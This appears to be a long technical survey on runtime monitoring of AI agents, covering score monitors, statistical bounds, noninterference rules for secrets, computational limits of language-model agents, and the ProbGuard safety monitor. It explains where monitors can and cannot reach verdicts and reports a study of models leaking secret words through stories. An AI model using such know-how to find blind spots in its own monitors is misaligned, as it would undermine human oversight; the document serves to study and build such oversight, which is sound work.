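The weights add up to 1. After n steps, the remaining weights add up to (1/2)ⁿ, so the final score is at least the score so far and at most (1/2)ⁿ higher. After ten steps, the rest of the trace can raise the score by at most 1/1,024, or just under 0.001. If the only errors in those steps are at the first and third, the score so far is 0.625 and the final score is at most 0.626.

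A monitor can give each sequence of up to ten marks its own state and stop updating after the tenth step. It needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 states, and its output is always within 0.001 of the true score. If we care only about the final score, reporting the middle of the remaining range halves the largest error, so nine steps and 1,023 states are enough for the same accuracy.

D is both safe and co-safe, so α and β are 0 and the theorem allows any δ above 0. Boker and colleagues prove that a numerical property is both safe and co-safe exactly when it is discounting, which means that for any chosen accuracy, some fixed number of steps always determines the value to that accuracy.

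An exact yes-or-no verdict on the score can still take arbitrarily long. Suppose the score must stay below 0.01, and the agent makes an error at each step where the binary expansion of 0.01 has a 1. However many steps have matched the expansion, the final score could still fall on either side of 0.01. A monitor that must answer by a fixed step therefore needs some tolerance around 0.01.

The score is easy to monitor because steps after the tenth barely affect it. An agent that starts with ten correct steps and then makes only errors scores less than 0.001. Multiplying the weight by 0.999 at each step, instead of by one half, makes more of the log count, but all the steps after the first 6,905 still contribute less than 0.001 in total.

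To monitor a long run, Cano and colleagues start a new discounted sum at every step. They also allow weights on past steps. With our weights and a tolerance of 0.0005 on either side of the limit, the verdict for each step is ready at most nine steps later. Several sums are pending at any time, and a monitor can store each in its own register. In general, fewer registers are not enough, because Cano and colleagues prove that for every k, some monitoring task with a delay of k steps needs at least k registers.

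### Why the limiting average has no such monitor

After any prefix, the limiting average can still be anything from 0 to 1, so α and β must both be 1. The theorem then gives an error bound of just over 2, which is useless for an average between 0 and 1.

No finite-state monitor does better than always answering one half. Suppose a monitor with k states outputs an estimate after every step, and we take the upper limit of these estimates as its final answer. Suppose also that it reads k correct steps, then k errors, and that this pattern repeats forever. The monitor must visit some state twice within each block, so we can lengthen any block by repeating the steps between those visits. Making the correct blocks longer and longer brings the limiting error rate to 0, and doing the same to the error blocks instead brings it to 1. Neither change affects which states the monitor visits infinitely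 often, so its final answer is the same for both traces and is wrong by at least one half on one of them.

A monitor with counters can output Aₙ, and the limiting average is defined as the upper limit of Aₙ. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* gives a similar monitor for average response time that uses three counters and division. Its estimate can keep rising and falling, and the log alone never bounds how far the estimate is from the final value.

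### What statistics can add

To say more about the future, we have to assume something about how the errors arise. The simplest assumption is that every step has the same unknown probability p of being an error, independently of the others. The limiting average then equals p with probability 1, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the estimate:

P(|Aₙ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

This bound requires 73,778 steps to estimate p to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. Far fewer steps are enough if the agent makes no errors, because an agent with an error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 steps without an error.

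Real agents may well break both assumptions. One mistake can cause others later in the same task, and p can change when the operator updates the model or staff start sending a new kind of request. Azuma's inequality doesn't require independence. If pᵢ is the probability of an error at step i given everything before it, the same bound holds with the average of p₁, …, pₙ in place of p. But this average covers only the steps already taken. A claim about the limiting average still requires assuming that future probabilities will resemble past ones, which we can't establish from any log.

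Cano and colleagues apply Azuma's inequality to discounted sums, which don't require this assumption because the unseen steps have little weight. Their monitors use the observed errors to estimate the discounted sum of the probabilities pᵢ. If the weights halve at each step, the estimate depends on so few steps that chance dominates, and the 95% margin is about ±0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.999 and weights that again add up to 1, the margin falls to about ±0.03, which is still too wide to check a limit of 1%. More observations do not eliminate this margin, because the later ones have almost no weight.

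A 95% guarantee can apply to each verdict separately or to the whole run. If each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, a million verdicts could include about 50,000 mistakes. Cano and colleagues also give a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, every verdict in the whole run is correct. They allow the verdicts about step t, counted from 0, a total error probability of 6δ/(π²(t + 1)²). These allowances add up to δ over the endless run, but the margins become wider for later steps.

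## The output does not depend on a secret: a rule about several traces at once

Each rule so far applies to one trace at a time, and an agent keeps the rule if all of its possible traces do. Confidentiality rules often apply to several traces at once. Suppose the company's cash balance is secret, and the office agent looks it up while answering a supplier who asks when an invoice will be paid. The manager requires that what the supplier sees not depend on the balance. For now, assume the agent is deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same actions.

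| Run | Supplier asks | Balance (secret) | Agent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "When will you pay?" | low | "in 60 days" |
| 2 | "When will you pay?" | high | "in 30 days" |

Neither trace shows a violation by itself. An agent that always answers "in 60 days" could have produced the first, and one that always answers "in 30 days" could have produced the second, and both agents follow the rule. But if one agent produced both traces, its answer depends on the balance, because nothing else differed.

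No set of traces can express this rule. Suppose some set P did, so that an agent complied exactly when all its traces were in P. The two agents with fixed answers comply, so P contains both runs in the table. If the balance can only be low or high and this is the only question, those two runs are the only traces of the agent that leaks the balance. That agent would therefore comply too, which contradicts the fact that it breaks the rule.

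### Hyperproperties and noninterference

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a system by the set of all traces it can produce. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is a member. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every subset of P. A limit on the mean response time within each run is an ordinary property, but a limit on the mean over all runs requires a hyperproperty, because fast runs can offset a slow one.

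Noninterference is the classic confidentiality rule. In Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's version from 1982, removing the commands of users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance see. Two later versions are:

- observational determinism, which requires any two traces with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs;
- generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two traces, some third trace has the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second.

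The manager's rule is an example of observational determinism. Generalized noninterference, by contrast, permits a system to behave in several ways on the same inputs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies this rule. But if a developer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. Removing possible traces can therefore make a system break a hyperproperty such as generalized noninterference, although it can never make a system break an ordinary property.

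### Rules that a few prefixes can refute

Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties. For a set M of finite prefixes and a system T, M ≤ T means that every prefix in M begins some trace in T. A hyperproperty H is k-safety if every system T outside H has a set M of at most k finite prefixes such that M ≤ T and every system T′ with M ≤ T′ is also outside H.

Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. Observational determinism is 2-safety, and the two runs in the table together violate it. For a larger k, suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The rule that the system never outputs all k shares, even over many runs, is k-safety. If the rule must hold for secrets with any number of shares, no fixed k is enough, but each system that breaks the rule still has a finite set of prefixes that proves the violation.

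We cannot refute generalized noninterference this way, because however many prefixes we have seen, the system may also have the traces that would complete the required matches.

### Running two copies side by side

Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety rule on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety rule on k copies of it. For k = 2, each trace of the combined system is a sequence of pairs (t[0], t′[0]), (t[1], t′[1]) and so on, where t and t′ are traces of the original. A pair of prefixes that violates the rule becomes a single bad prefix of the combined trace.

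We can write the rule in HyperLTL, a logic that *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced. It adds the quantifiers ∀π ("for every trace π") and ∃π ("there is a trace π") to LTL, and subscripts show which trace each event belongs to. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, give this version of observational determinism:

∀π ∀π′ (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′).

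The public outputs must agree at every position until the public inputs first differ, if they ever do. A monitor for one pair of traces needs three states and starts in *matching*. If the public inputs differ, it moves to *released*, because the agent may then answer differently. If the public outputs differ while the public inputs still agree, it moves to *violated*.

The monitor has to compare corresponding events. An agent might make three look-ups before its answer in one run and five in the other, so comparing the traces position by position would show a difference even if the answers were identical. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) notes that such rules require the traces to be aligned at least on their public events. We could align them by pausing whichever copy is ahead. But if the supplier can see how long the answer took, the delay is also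 a public output and the comparison must include it.

Two copies can also enforce the rule. In a technique called secure multi-execution, one copy receives default values in place of secrets. If the supplier receives only that copy's messages, those messages cannot depend on the balance. Only one copy can carry out each real action, or the agent would pay each invoice twice.

### Which rules allow a verdict

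A monitor often sees runs one after another instead of in pairs. Its observation is then a finite set of prefixes, which grows when a prefix gets longer or a new run starts. A final verdict must stay correct however the set grows. For nontrivial rules, the possible verdicts depend on the rule's quantifiers.

| Form | Example | "Satisfied" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| for every trace | any two runs with the same question give the same answer | never | possible |
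| there is a trace | some two runs with the same question give different answers | possible | never |
| for every trace, there is a trace | every run has a matching run with a blank balance and the same answer | usually never | usually never |

A monitor can never declare a rule of the first form satisfied, because a new pair of runs could always break it. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) prove in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* that a nontrivial rule of this form is monitorable if and only if at least one finite set of prefixes refutes it. One such set is enough because its prefixes could still appear in new runs, whatever the monitor has already seen.

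Finkbeiner and colleagues had given a stricter condition, under which every observed pair must still be able to violate the rule. This would exclude their own formula for observational determinism, since a pair whose public inputs differ at the first event can never violate that formula. They also state that a modified version of Bauer's algorithm decides monitorability for formulas with only one kind of quantifier, and that this problem is PSPACE-complete. But a nontrivial rule with a single "for every" is monitorable exactly when its LTL part is not a liveness property, and testing for liveness is EXPSPACE-complete.

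The third form usually prevents any verdict. If an observed run has no match, a matching run may still appear. If every observed run has a match, the next run may lack one. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, make this exact for rules which say that for every trace there is a trace such that a condition F relates their events at every position. Such a rule is not monitorable exactly when both of the following hold:

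- Some event does not satisfy F when paired with itself. Otherwise each trace could serve as its own match, and every system would satisfy the rule.
- Every event satisfies F when paired with some event. Otherwise an event without a possible partner would refute the rule as soon as it occurred.

Limiting the number of runs can make a verdict possible again. If the agent will run only 20 times, the monitor can decide after the last run whether each run had a match. That verdict covers only those 20 runs, not others the agent could have produced.

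Knowledge of the system can also help. Chalupa and colleagues replace "there is a trace" with a search through traces that a function constructs. For the rule about blank balances, the function would have to produce every answer the agent could give when the balance is blank. An observed answer outside that set would then prove a violation. If the function omits a possible answer, the monitor can raise a false alarm.

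### Getting several runs from one agent

*Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits* (2022) points out that earlier methods rely on assumptions such as the ability to restart a run or access to all of a system's executions. An office agent that never stops produces only one trace. Its operator could treat each conversation as a separate run, but comparing these runs is fair only if the agent starts each one in the same state. If it remembers earlier conversations, they may explain why two suppliers got different answers.

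Memory can be a problem too. If every supplier asks the same question, the monitor can keep the first answer and compare all later ones with it. If the questions vary, it must keep one answer for each different question, so its store grows like a table of payees. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce the memory needed by discarding traces that add no new requirements and storing shared beginnings only once.

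### When the agent samples its output

Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same agent can answer "in 60 days" in one run and "in 30 days" in another, even when the balance is the same. A difference between two outputs therefore no longer proves that the output depends on the secret.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, then sends a secret bit unchanged on heads and flipped on tails. The output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is, so someone who sees only the output learns nothing about the secret. Perfect encryption, as Clarkson and Schneider define it, works the same way, because every message gives the same probability distribution over encrypted texts.

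The rule has to be about distributions. For all secrets s₁ and s₂, all public inputs i and every finite sequence o of public outputs, it requires

P(o | s₁, i) = P(o | s₂, i).

This is probabilistic noninterference, which James Gray developed in the early 1990s. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) expresses it as conditional independence, meaning that the next public output is independent of the secret inputs given the public history.

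Generalized noninterference is too weak here because it restricts only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. Under plain sampling, almost any text has some chance of appearing. An agent that answers "in 60 days" 99% of the time when the balance is low and 1% of the time when it is high could satisfy the rule while giving the supplier strong evidence of whether the balance is low or high.

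Clarkson and Schneider show that finitely many prefixes can refute probabilistic noninterference if the system has finitely many states and the traces record the probability of each step. An ordinary log doesn't record these probabilities, so any finite set of outputs could be a coincidence. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) samples runs under each secret and checks whether a chosen output occurs about equally often. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,476 independent runs with each balance are enough to estimate the difference in how often the agent answers "in 60 days" to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

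Free text can depend on a secret in many ways that such a count misses. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, therefore used a second model as a reader. They gave each writing model a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked for a story. The reader then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word, so guessing would succeed half the time.

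| Model, as writer and reader | Stories, "do not reveal" | Stories, "actively hide" | Short jokes, "do not reveal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 50.0% |

No story contained its secret word. Scores far below 50% are also evidence of dependence, because anyone who reversed the reader's choices would usually be right. When told to hide the word, most models wrote about things so remote from it that the avoidance could be detected. Each figure for stories comes from 420 trials that reuse pairs drawn from only 15 secrets, so the trials are not independent and the reported significance is overstated, but the effect also appeared with two other sets of words.

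A score near 50% does not prove independence, since a better reader might score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for DeepSeek itself. The jokes are harder to judge. Opus wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four. If those four secrets always lead to the library joke, the output depends on the secret even though nothing in the joke hints at it. We would need many jokes for each secret to distinguish such dependence from chance.

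### A rule for single traces instead

Because comparing distributions takes so many runs, designers often use a stricter rule that a monitor can check on one trace. For the office agent, the rule could forbid sending anything to outsiders after the agent looks up a secret. This is an ordinary safety rule, and a gate with two states can enforce it, just as Schneider's security automaton stops messages after a program reads a file.

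If the log covers every secret source and every public output, this rule guarantees noninterference, even for an agent that samples, because the agent can send messages only before its first secret look-up, when it has no secret for them to depend on. The rule also forbids harmless messages, such as telling a supplier the office's opening hours after looking up the balance.

Systems that track labels have a similar problem. In the agents that *SPA* (2026) describes, the context's label combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen, so one secret record can restrict all later output. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) relaxes this with a separate model call that sees only the protected records and the proposed message, and approves the message if the two are unrelated in meaning. Holtzman and West's results suggest that this check could miss some dependence, because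 a story can reflect a secret without mentioning it.

A looser rule forbids only sending text copied from a secret source. It allows the message about opening hours, but it also allows both answers in the first table, since neither "in 60 days" nor "in 30 days" contains the balance.

Careful label tracking can do better than either rule. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation carries a label. A program can handle a secret in a temporary copy of a conversation and then discard the copy, so the main conversation stays public unless the program uses the result there. They proved in the proof assistant Lean that every program in the language satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. The theorem compares all runs, although the interpreter tracks only the current one. If the model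 is deterministic, the theorem reduces to the usual comparison of two runs.

The theorem lets a secret affect whether a run finishes. This can make two output distributions differ by at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. The difference is small if runs nearly always finish, but an observer who can trigger many runs may learn more with each one. An observer can also learn from an action the agent did not take, and a tracker misses this if it updates labels only for actions that occur. Label tracking also does not protect a secret that enters from an unlabelled source or affects something visible outside the log, such as response time.

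## Language-model agents: when the internal state is finite and when it is not

A monitor that reads only the log gives the same verdict on the same log, whichever agent produced it. Someone who also knows how the agent works can sometimes conclude more. How much more depends largely on whether the agent has finitely many configurations. A configuration is everything that determines the agent's next step, including the language model's current input and any files the agent can read back.

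### A fixed window gives a finite-state machine

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. To choose each new token, it uses the text in its context window to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens, the window holds at most L of them, the model stores every number with a fixed number of digits, and the agent has no other memory. We can prove in four steps that this agent is a finite-state machine.

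1. There are Vᵏ different texts of k tokens, so the window has 1 + V + V² + … + V^L possible contents, which is a finite number.
2. To save time, the software may keep intermediate results from earlier tokens. These are a limited number of values with a fixed number of digits, so they too have finitely many combinations. Without the limit on digits, a single value could encode the whole history.
3. The model's parameters stay the same while the agent runs, so the configuration determines the probability of each next token.
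4. When the window is full, a fixed rule makes room, for example by dropping the oldest token. The next configuration therefore depends only on the present one, the new token and any input that arrives, such as a message or the result of a tool call.

The machine is deterministic if the model always picks the most probable token, because each configuration and input then lead to exactly one next configuration. If the model samples its tokens instead, several next configurations are possible, each with a fixed probability, and the machine is probabilistic. Without input, a sampling agent is a finite Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probability of each possible next state.

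A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000,000 tokens has about (10⁵)^(10⁶) = 10^5,000,000 possible contexts. Storing any one of them takes only 16.6 million bits, or about two megabytes, just as a counter with a million states fits in 20 bits.

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) also states the converse, that models with a finite context can do everything finite-state machines can. The theorem assumes that the model's output is deterministic and that the model can be any function from context windows to tokens. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, cannot compute every such function.

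### When the text outgrows the window

An agent often has to handle more text than its context window can hold. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) shows that what the agent can compute then depends on the context manager, the software that decides which text the model sees.

Many coding agents summarise older text when the context window is nearly full. Everything such an agent retains about the past must fit in the window, so it is still a finite-state machine. It cannot check whether two texts are identical, or whether a sum is correct, for texts and numbers of every length.

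Another kind of manager keeps all the text in a queue. It shows the model the oldest tokens, removes the first of them and adds the model's new token at the end. The queue stays at its original length of n tokens, so it has only finitely many configurations for each n. Even with a window of two tokens, such systems can carry out any computation that needs memory proportional to n. If the model may add two tokens at each step, the queue can grow, and such systems are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation.

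The context manager can also do all the computation itself. Cui and colleagues point out that a system whose manager can run Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of which model it contains.

### How files remove the bound

A Turing machine consists of a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape of cells. At each step, it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. A language model can supply the rules while a file serves as the tape. The software gives the model the current symbol and the machine's state, and the model outputs a new symbol, a new state and a direction. The model has to handle only finitely many cases correctly, but the file can hold a text of any length, so the agent has infinitely many configurations.

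Suppose the manager approves some number of refunds and then asks the office agent to issue exactly that many. A deterministic agent with N configurations cannot do this for every number. Two of the N + 1 numbers from 0 to N must leave the agent in the same configuration, so it issues the same number of refunds for both. An agent that keeps a tally in a file can do it, even when the tally has too many digits for its context window, by reading and changing one digit at a time.

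An external store does not always make an agent's memory unbounded. If the agent finds its notes by search terms that fit in its context window, it has only finitely many terms to use. If each term also retrieves a note of limited length, the agent can retrieve only a finite amount of information in total. Viriyasuthee therefore requires the retrieval system itself to keep track of a position that can grow without limit, as a Turing machine does with its place on the tape.

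### Agents with a stack, and agents that can reread everything

Agents whose only unlimited memory is a stack fall between these extremes. Viriyasuthee represents an agent's work as a graph of tasks, each with a goal and a response drawn from finite sets. The agent sees its current task and a limited number of neighbouring ones.

If the agent can return to any task and rewrite that task's response, it is Turing-complete. If it can only open subtasks, finish them and return to the parent task, with a limited number of subtasks per task, it has the power of a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack. Letting it retrieve earlier results by references of unlimited length makes it Turing-complete again.

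Retrieval also saves time. If each of n tasks needs the results of all the earlier ones, an agent without retrieval has to redo shared work and needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ operations, or 524,288 for 20 tasks. With retrieval, the number of operations grows in proportion to n² log n.

*Are Agents Just Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar classification. Its first version, from October 2025, assigned familiar designs to classes, including ReAct, a pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It classified ReAct as Turing-complete, whereas Viriyasuthee places it at the level of a pushdown automaton. The two classifications make different assumptions about memory, and the name "ReAct" does not imply either assumption.

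The January 2026 version, retitled *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, instead classifies an agent by the memory limits its software enforces. A ReAct agent may be finite-state if it rereads only a bounded part of its history, and is Turing-complete if it can store and reread text without limit. This approach is better because developers can check a storage limit, unlike a label.

The first version classified the input sequences that bring an agent to a finished state. The new version classifies traces of inputs and actions, together with their probabilities. If the controller is finite-state, its possible traces form a regular set, and a finite Markov chain gives their probabilities. If the probabilities of a tool's behaviour are unknown, a Markov decision process, which leaves some choices open, replaces the chain.

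Koohestani and colleagues describe three designs for an agent that books flights. In the finite-state design, the agent fills in a destination, date and budget, asks for confirmation and then books. A program can compute the probability that this agent books without confirmation. In the second design, the agent puts subtasks such as checking a calendar on a stack, and in the third, it can save and reread notes without limit.

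These classifications assume that all information influencing the model's choices passes through the memory the designer declared. They also assume that the arguments of tool calls come from a finite set, or that the designer has grouped them into finitely many classes. The classifications cover only the controller, so an agent classified as finite-state could still store unlimited information in a tool's database and read it back later.

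### Two theorems that seem to conflict

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can simulate any given Turing machine on inputs of any length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with finite precision is Turing-complete. Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions about what can grow.

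Li and Wang use the window as a queue. Each token records one tape symbol and a state of the machine. The model reads the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest, then appends the next token, and the oldest drops out of the window. If the machine uses s tape cells and runs for t steps, the window must have a length proportional to s, and the model generates a number of tokens proportional to t × s.

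The model finds the oldest token using its position code, the numbers that represent how far back each token is. This code has to mark the far end of the window, so a longer input needs a longer window and a new code. All the other parameters stay the same. With a fixed window length, the system is a finite-state machine.

Qiao and colleagues also fix the position code, but let the model attend to its whole input, however long. With a fixed number of digits, their position code repeats after some number C of positions. The weight on each earlier token is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If an input repeats one block enough times, adding C more copies makes no difference. Either the added copies' scores round to zero, or the sum is already too large to represent, so every weight becomes zero.

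The model must therefore give the same answer to some sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1 that have different totals, so no transformer of this kind can do arithmetic correctly on all inputs. The proof uses enormous inputs, though. With four decimal places, it can require about six trillion additional copies for each layer of the network.

They also prove that an agent built from finite-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine if its memory can grow. One model decides whether to stop, another works out the next step, and simple tools update the memory. The models' size depends on the Turing machine but not on the input. Their definition gives the first model the entire memory as input, so the agent has no fixed window. A fixed window can also be enough, as with the growing queue that Cui and colleagues describe.

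| What stays fixed | What can grow | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| model and window | nothing | what a finite-state machine can |
| parameters and precision | window and position code, to suit the input | anything, if the window is long enough |
| the whole model, including its position code and precision | input and generated text, all visible to the model | not arithmetic on all inputs |
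| model and precision | external memory | anything |

Qiao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited precision, changing one token other than the last in an input of n tokens changes the scores of a transformer with D layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(D−1)/n. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so a model that must prefer its chosen token by a fixed margin fails to distinguish sums that differ in one digit once they are long enough. Whether a single transformer with unlimited precision and no such margin is Turing-complete remains open.

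### What training makes a model do

These theorems mostly show what is possible with some choice of parameters. Li and Wang, for instance, set the parameters by hand, and training may never find such values.

For *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 small networks on 15 tasks and tested them on longer inputs than they had seen in training. On tasks that finite-state machines cannot solve, the networks that succeeded usually had a stack or a tape. Transformers failed even on some tasks that need only two states, such as deciding whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s. These networks were far smaller than today's language models and did not write out their reasoning. Viriyasuthee also credits the paper with showing that models with a finite context are finite-state.

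A trained language model can nevertheless carry out the individual steps of a universal computation. Cui and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Dale Schuurmans showed that a model could perform every single-step operation of a Turing-complete language.

More recently, Qiao and colleagues tested Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one setting, the model had to answer in a single response, with written reasoning but no tools. In the other, it worked as an agent. At each step, it chose one operation and calculated the result, and a tool put that result in place of the operation in the stored expression, until only one number remained. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no feedback about mistakes.

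At 30 operators, the agents were more accurate than the single response by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions, an agent sometimes did only as well as the single response, or worse.

| GLM4.5-air, all 1,300 expressions | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |

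An expression with 30 operators fits easily in the context window of any of these models, so the finite number of states did not cause the single responses to fail. The experiment shows that short steps and stored intermediate results make a model more reliable, which is a separate matter from Turing-completeness.

The agents' errors also show how far a trained model can be from the ideal machine in a proof. If each step is correct with probability 99%, independently of the others, an agent completes 30 steps without an error about 74% of the time, and 1,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts. Over an endless run, an agent with any constant error rate above zero is certain to make a mistake eventually. An agent would have to find and correct its mistakes to simulate a Turing machine accurately for long.

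### Real disks are finite

No real agent has unlimited memory. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so it has 2^(8 × 10¹²) possible contents, a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. Strictly speaking, an agent with such a disk is a finite-state machine.

The unlimited model is still useful because an operator can add storage while the agent runs, so there may be no bound to state in advance. Even where a bound exists, no computer could go through all the configurations it allows, and this is true even of the million-token window without any disk. In practice, it matters more whether an agent has few enough configurations to examine than whether their number is finite.

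### The same monitor works for every agent

The three-state monitor for the deletion rule reports every unapproved deletion when it appears in the log, whether the agent has ten configurations or infinitely many. The number doesn't matter because the proof that the monitor is correct refers only to the events in the log. The same holds for any safety rule whose set of bad prefixes is regular.

Simple agents can still produce logs that are hard to monitor. A machine with three states can produce every log that has any number of approvals, then any number of refunds, and then only look-ups, but no finite-state monitor can tell in every case whether the refunds exceed the approvals. The memory a monitor needs depends on the rule it checks, and a more powerful agent does not by itself require a more powerful monitor.

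### Waiting for an answer that will never come

A monitor that knows how many configurations an agent has can reach verdicts that it could not justify from the log alone. Suppose a deterministic agent with N configurations receives a request and no further input. If it does not answer within N steps, it never will.

During those N steps, the agent is in N + 1 configurations, counting the one it starts in, so at least one configuration occurs twice. After the second occurrence, the agent repeats what it did after the first. None of those steps contained an answer, so the repetition contains none either. A monitor that knows N can therefore output "violated" for the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, although no log by itself justifies that verdict. A step is one generated token, so the log must show how many tokens the agent has generated.

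This is useful for a controller with 200 configurations but not for one with 10^5,000,000. A computer generating a billion tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 10²⁷ tokens. The first exact repetition of a complete configuration proves that the agent is in a loop, but repeated events in the log do not. An operator who can inspect the agent's configurations therefore does not have to wait for N steps.

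New input invalidates the argument, because a message from the manager may take the agent out of its loop. So does sampling, because an agent can leave the same configuration in different ways. We can then reason only about probabilities. Suppose the agent can reach an answer from every configuration, and let p be the smallest non-zero probability of any single step. Any N steps in a row then contain an answer with probability at least pᴺ. The probability of no answer in kN steps is at most

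(1 − pᴺ)ᵏ,

which tends to 0 as k grows. The agent therefore answers eventually with probability 1, but no finite silence proves that it will not.

If an agent has unlimited memory, no waiting time is long enough to establish that it will never answer a request, even if the agent is deterministic. For example, the agent from the discussion of deadlines, which answers every request but takes longer each time, can keep a count of past requests in a file. Because the file keeps changing, the agent need never return to an earlier configuration. No other general test can replace the time limit, because whether such an agent will eventually answer is undecidable.

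### When a model merges different configurations

Any finite model we use to recover such inferences must merge some configurations of the agent whose delays grow. If the model has k states, then among any k + 1 different numbers that the agent's file could hold, at least two correspond to the same model state, even though the agent would wait for different lengths of time before its next answer.

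Such a model can still be useful for safety. If it allows every step that any of the merged configurations allows, its traces include all of the agent's traces and some extra ones. If all the model's traces satisfy a safety rule, so do the agent's. If one of them breaks the rule, we have to check whether the agent can really produce that trace. If it can't, we can split the merged state that allowed it, as Koohestani and colleagues also recommend.

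The model is less useful for proving that the agent always answers. The agent's delays have no upper limit, so a model with k states must be able to go more than k steps without answering. During such a delay it visits some state twice, and it can repeat the loop between those visits forever. The model therefore contains a trace with no answer, although the agent always answers. We could exclude this trace by assuming that the loop ends, but that is what we wanted to prove.

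Merging states can also make estimated probabilities too high or too low. Suppose the office agent has one unused approval in half of its recorded runs and five in the other half, and the model has a single state for "some approvals left". After one more refund, the first half of the runs have no approvals left and the second half have four. The model estimates a 50% chance that none are left, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second, and recording more runs does not correct it.

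### ProbGuard: learning a model from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a finite model of an agent and uses it to warn of violations before they happen. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. A developer chooses yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is a state, and the developer marks some states as unsafe.
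2. ProbGuard converts recorded runs into sequences of states and counts the transitions between them.
3. It turns the counts into a Markov chain. If the runs left state i on nᵢ occasions, nᵢⱼ of them for state j, and kᵢ transitions from i are possible, the estimated probability of going from i to j is (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ). Adding 1 to each count prevents the model from treating a rare transition as impossible.
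4. A program computes, for each state, the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state.
5. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the model's prompt.

For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard runs the Markov chain alongside a countdown like the one for the office agent's answers. One traffic rule gives a car ten seconds to start after the light turns green, and the countdown divides those ten seconds into 100 steps.

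For an endless run, step 4 needs a time limit. If the chain can reach an unsafe state from every other state, it will eventually reach one with probability 1, so the probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every starting state. Finite tasks avoid this problem because a run can end safely.

In the household tests, GPT-4o mini controlled a simulated robot, and ProbGuard learned from 30 runs of each task.

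| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the model, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning the model prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs and kept about four-fifths of the completed tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds when the probabilities were computed in advance.

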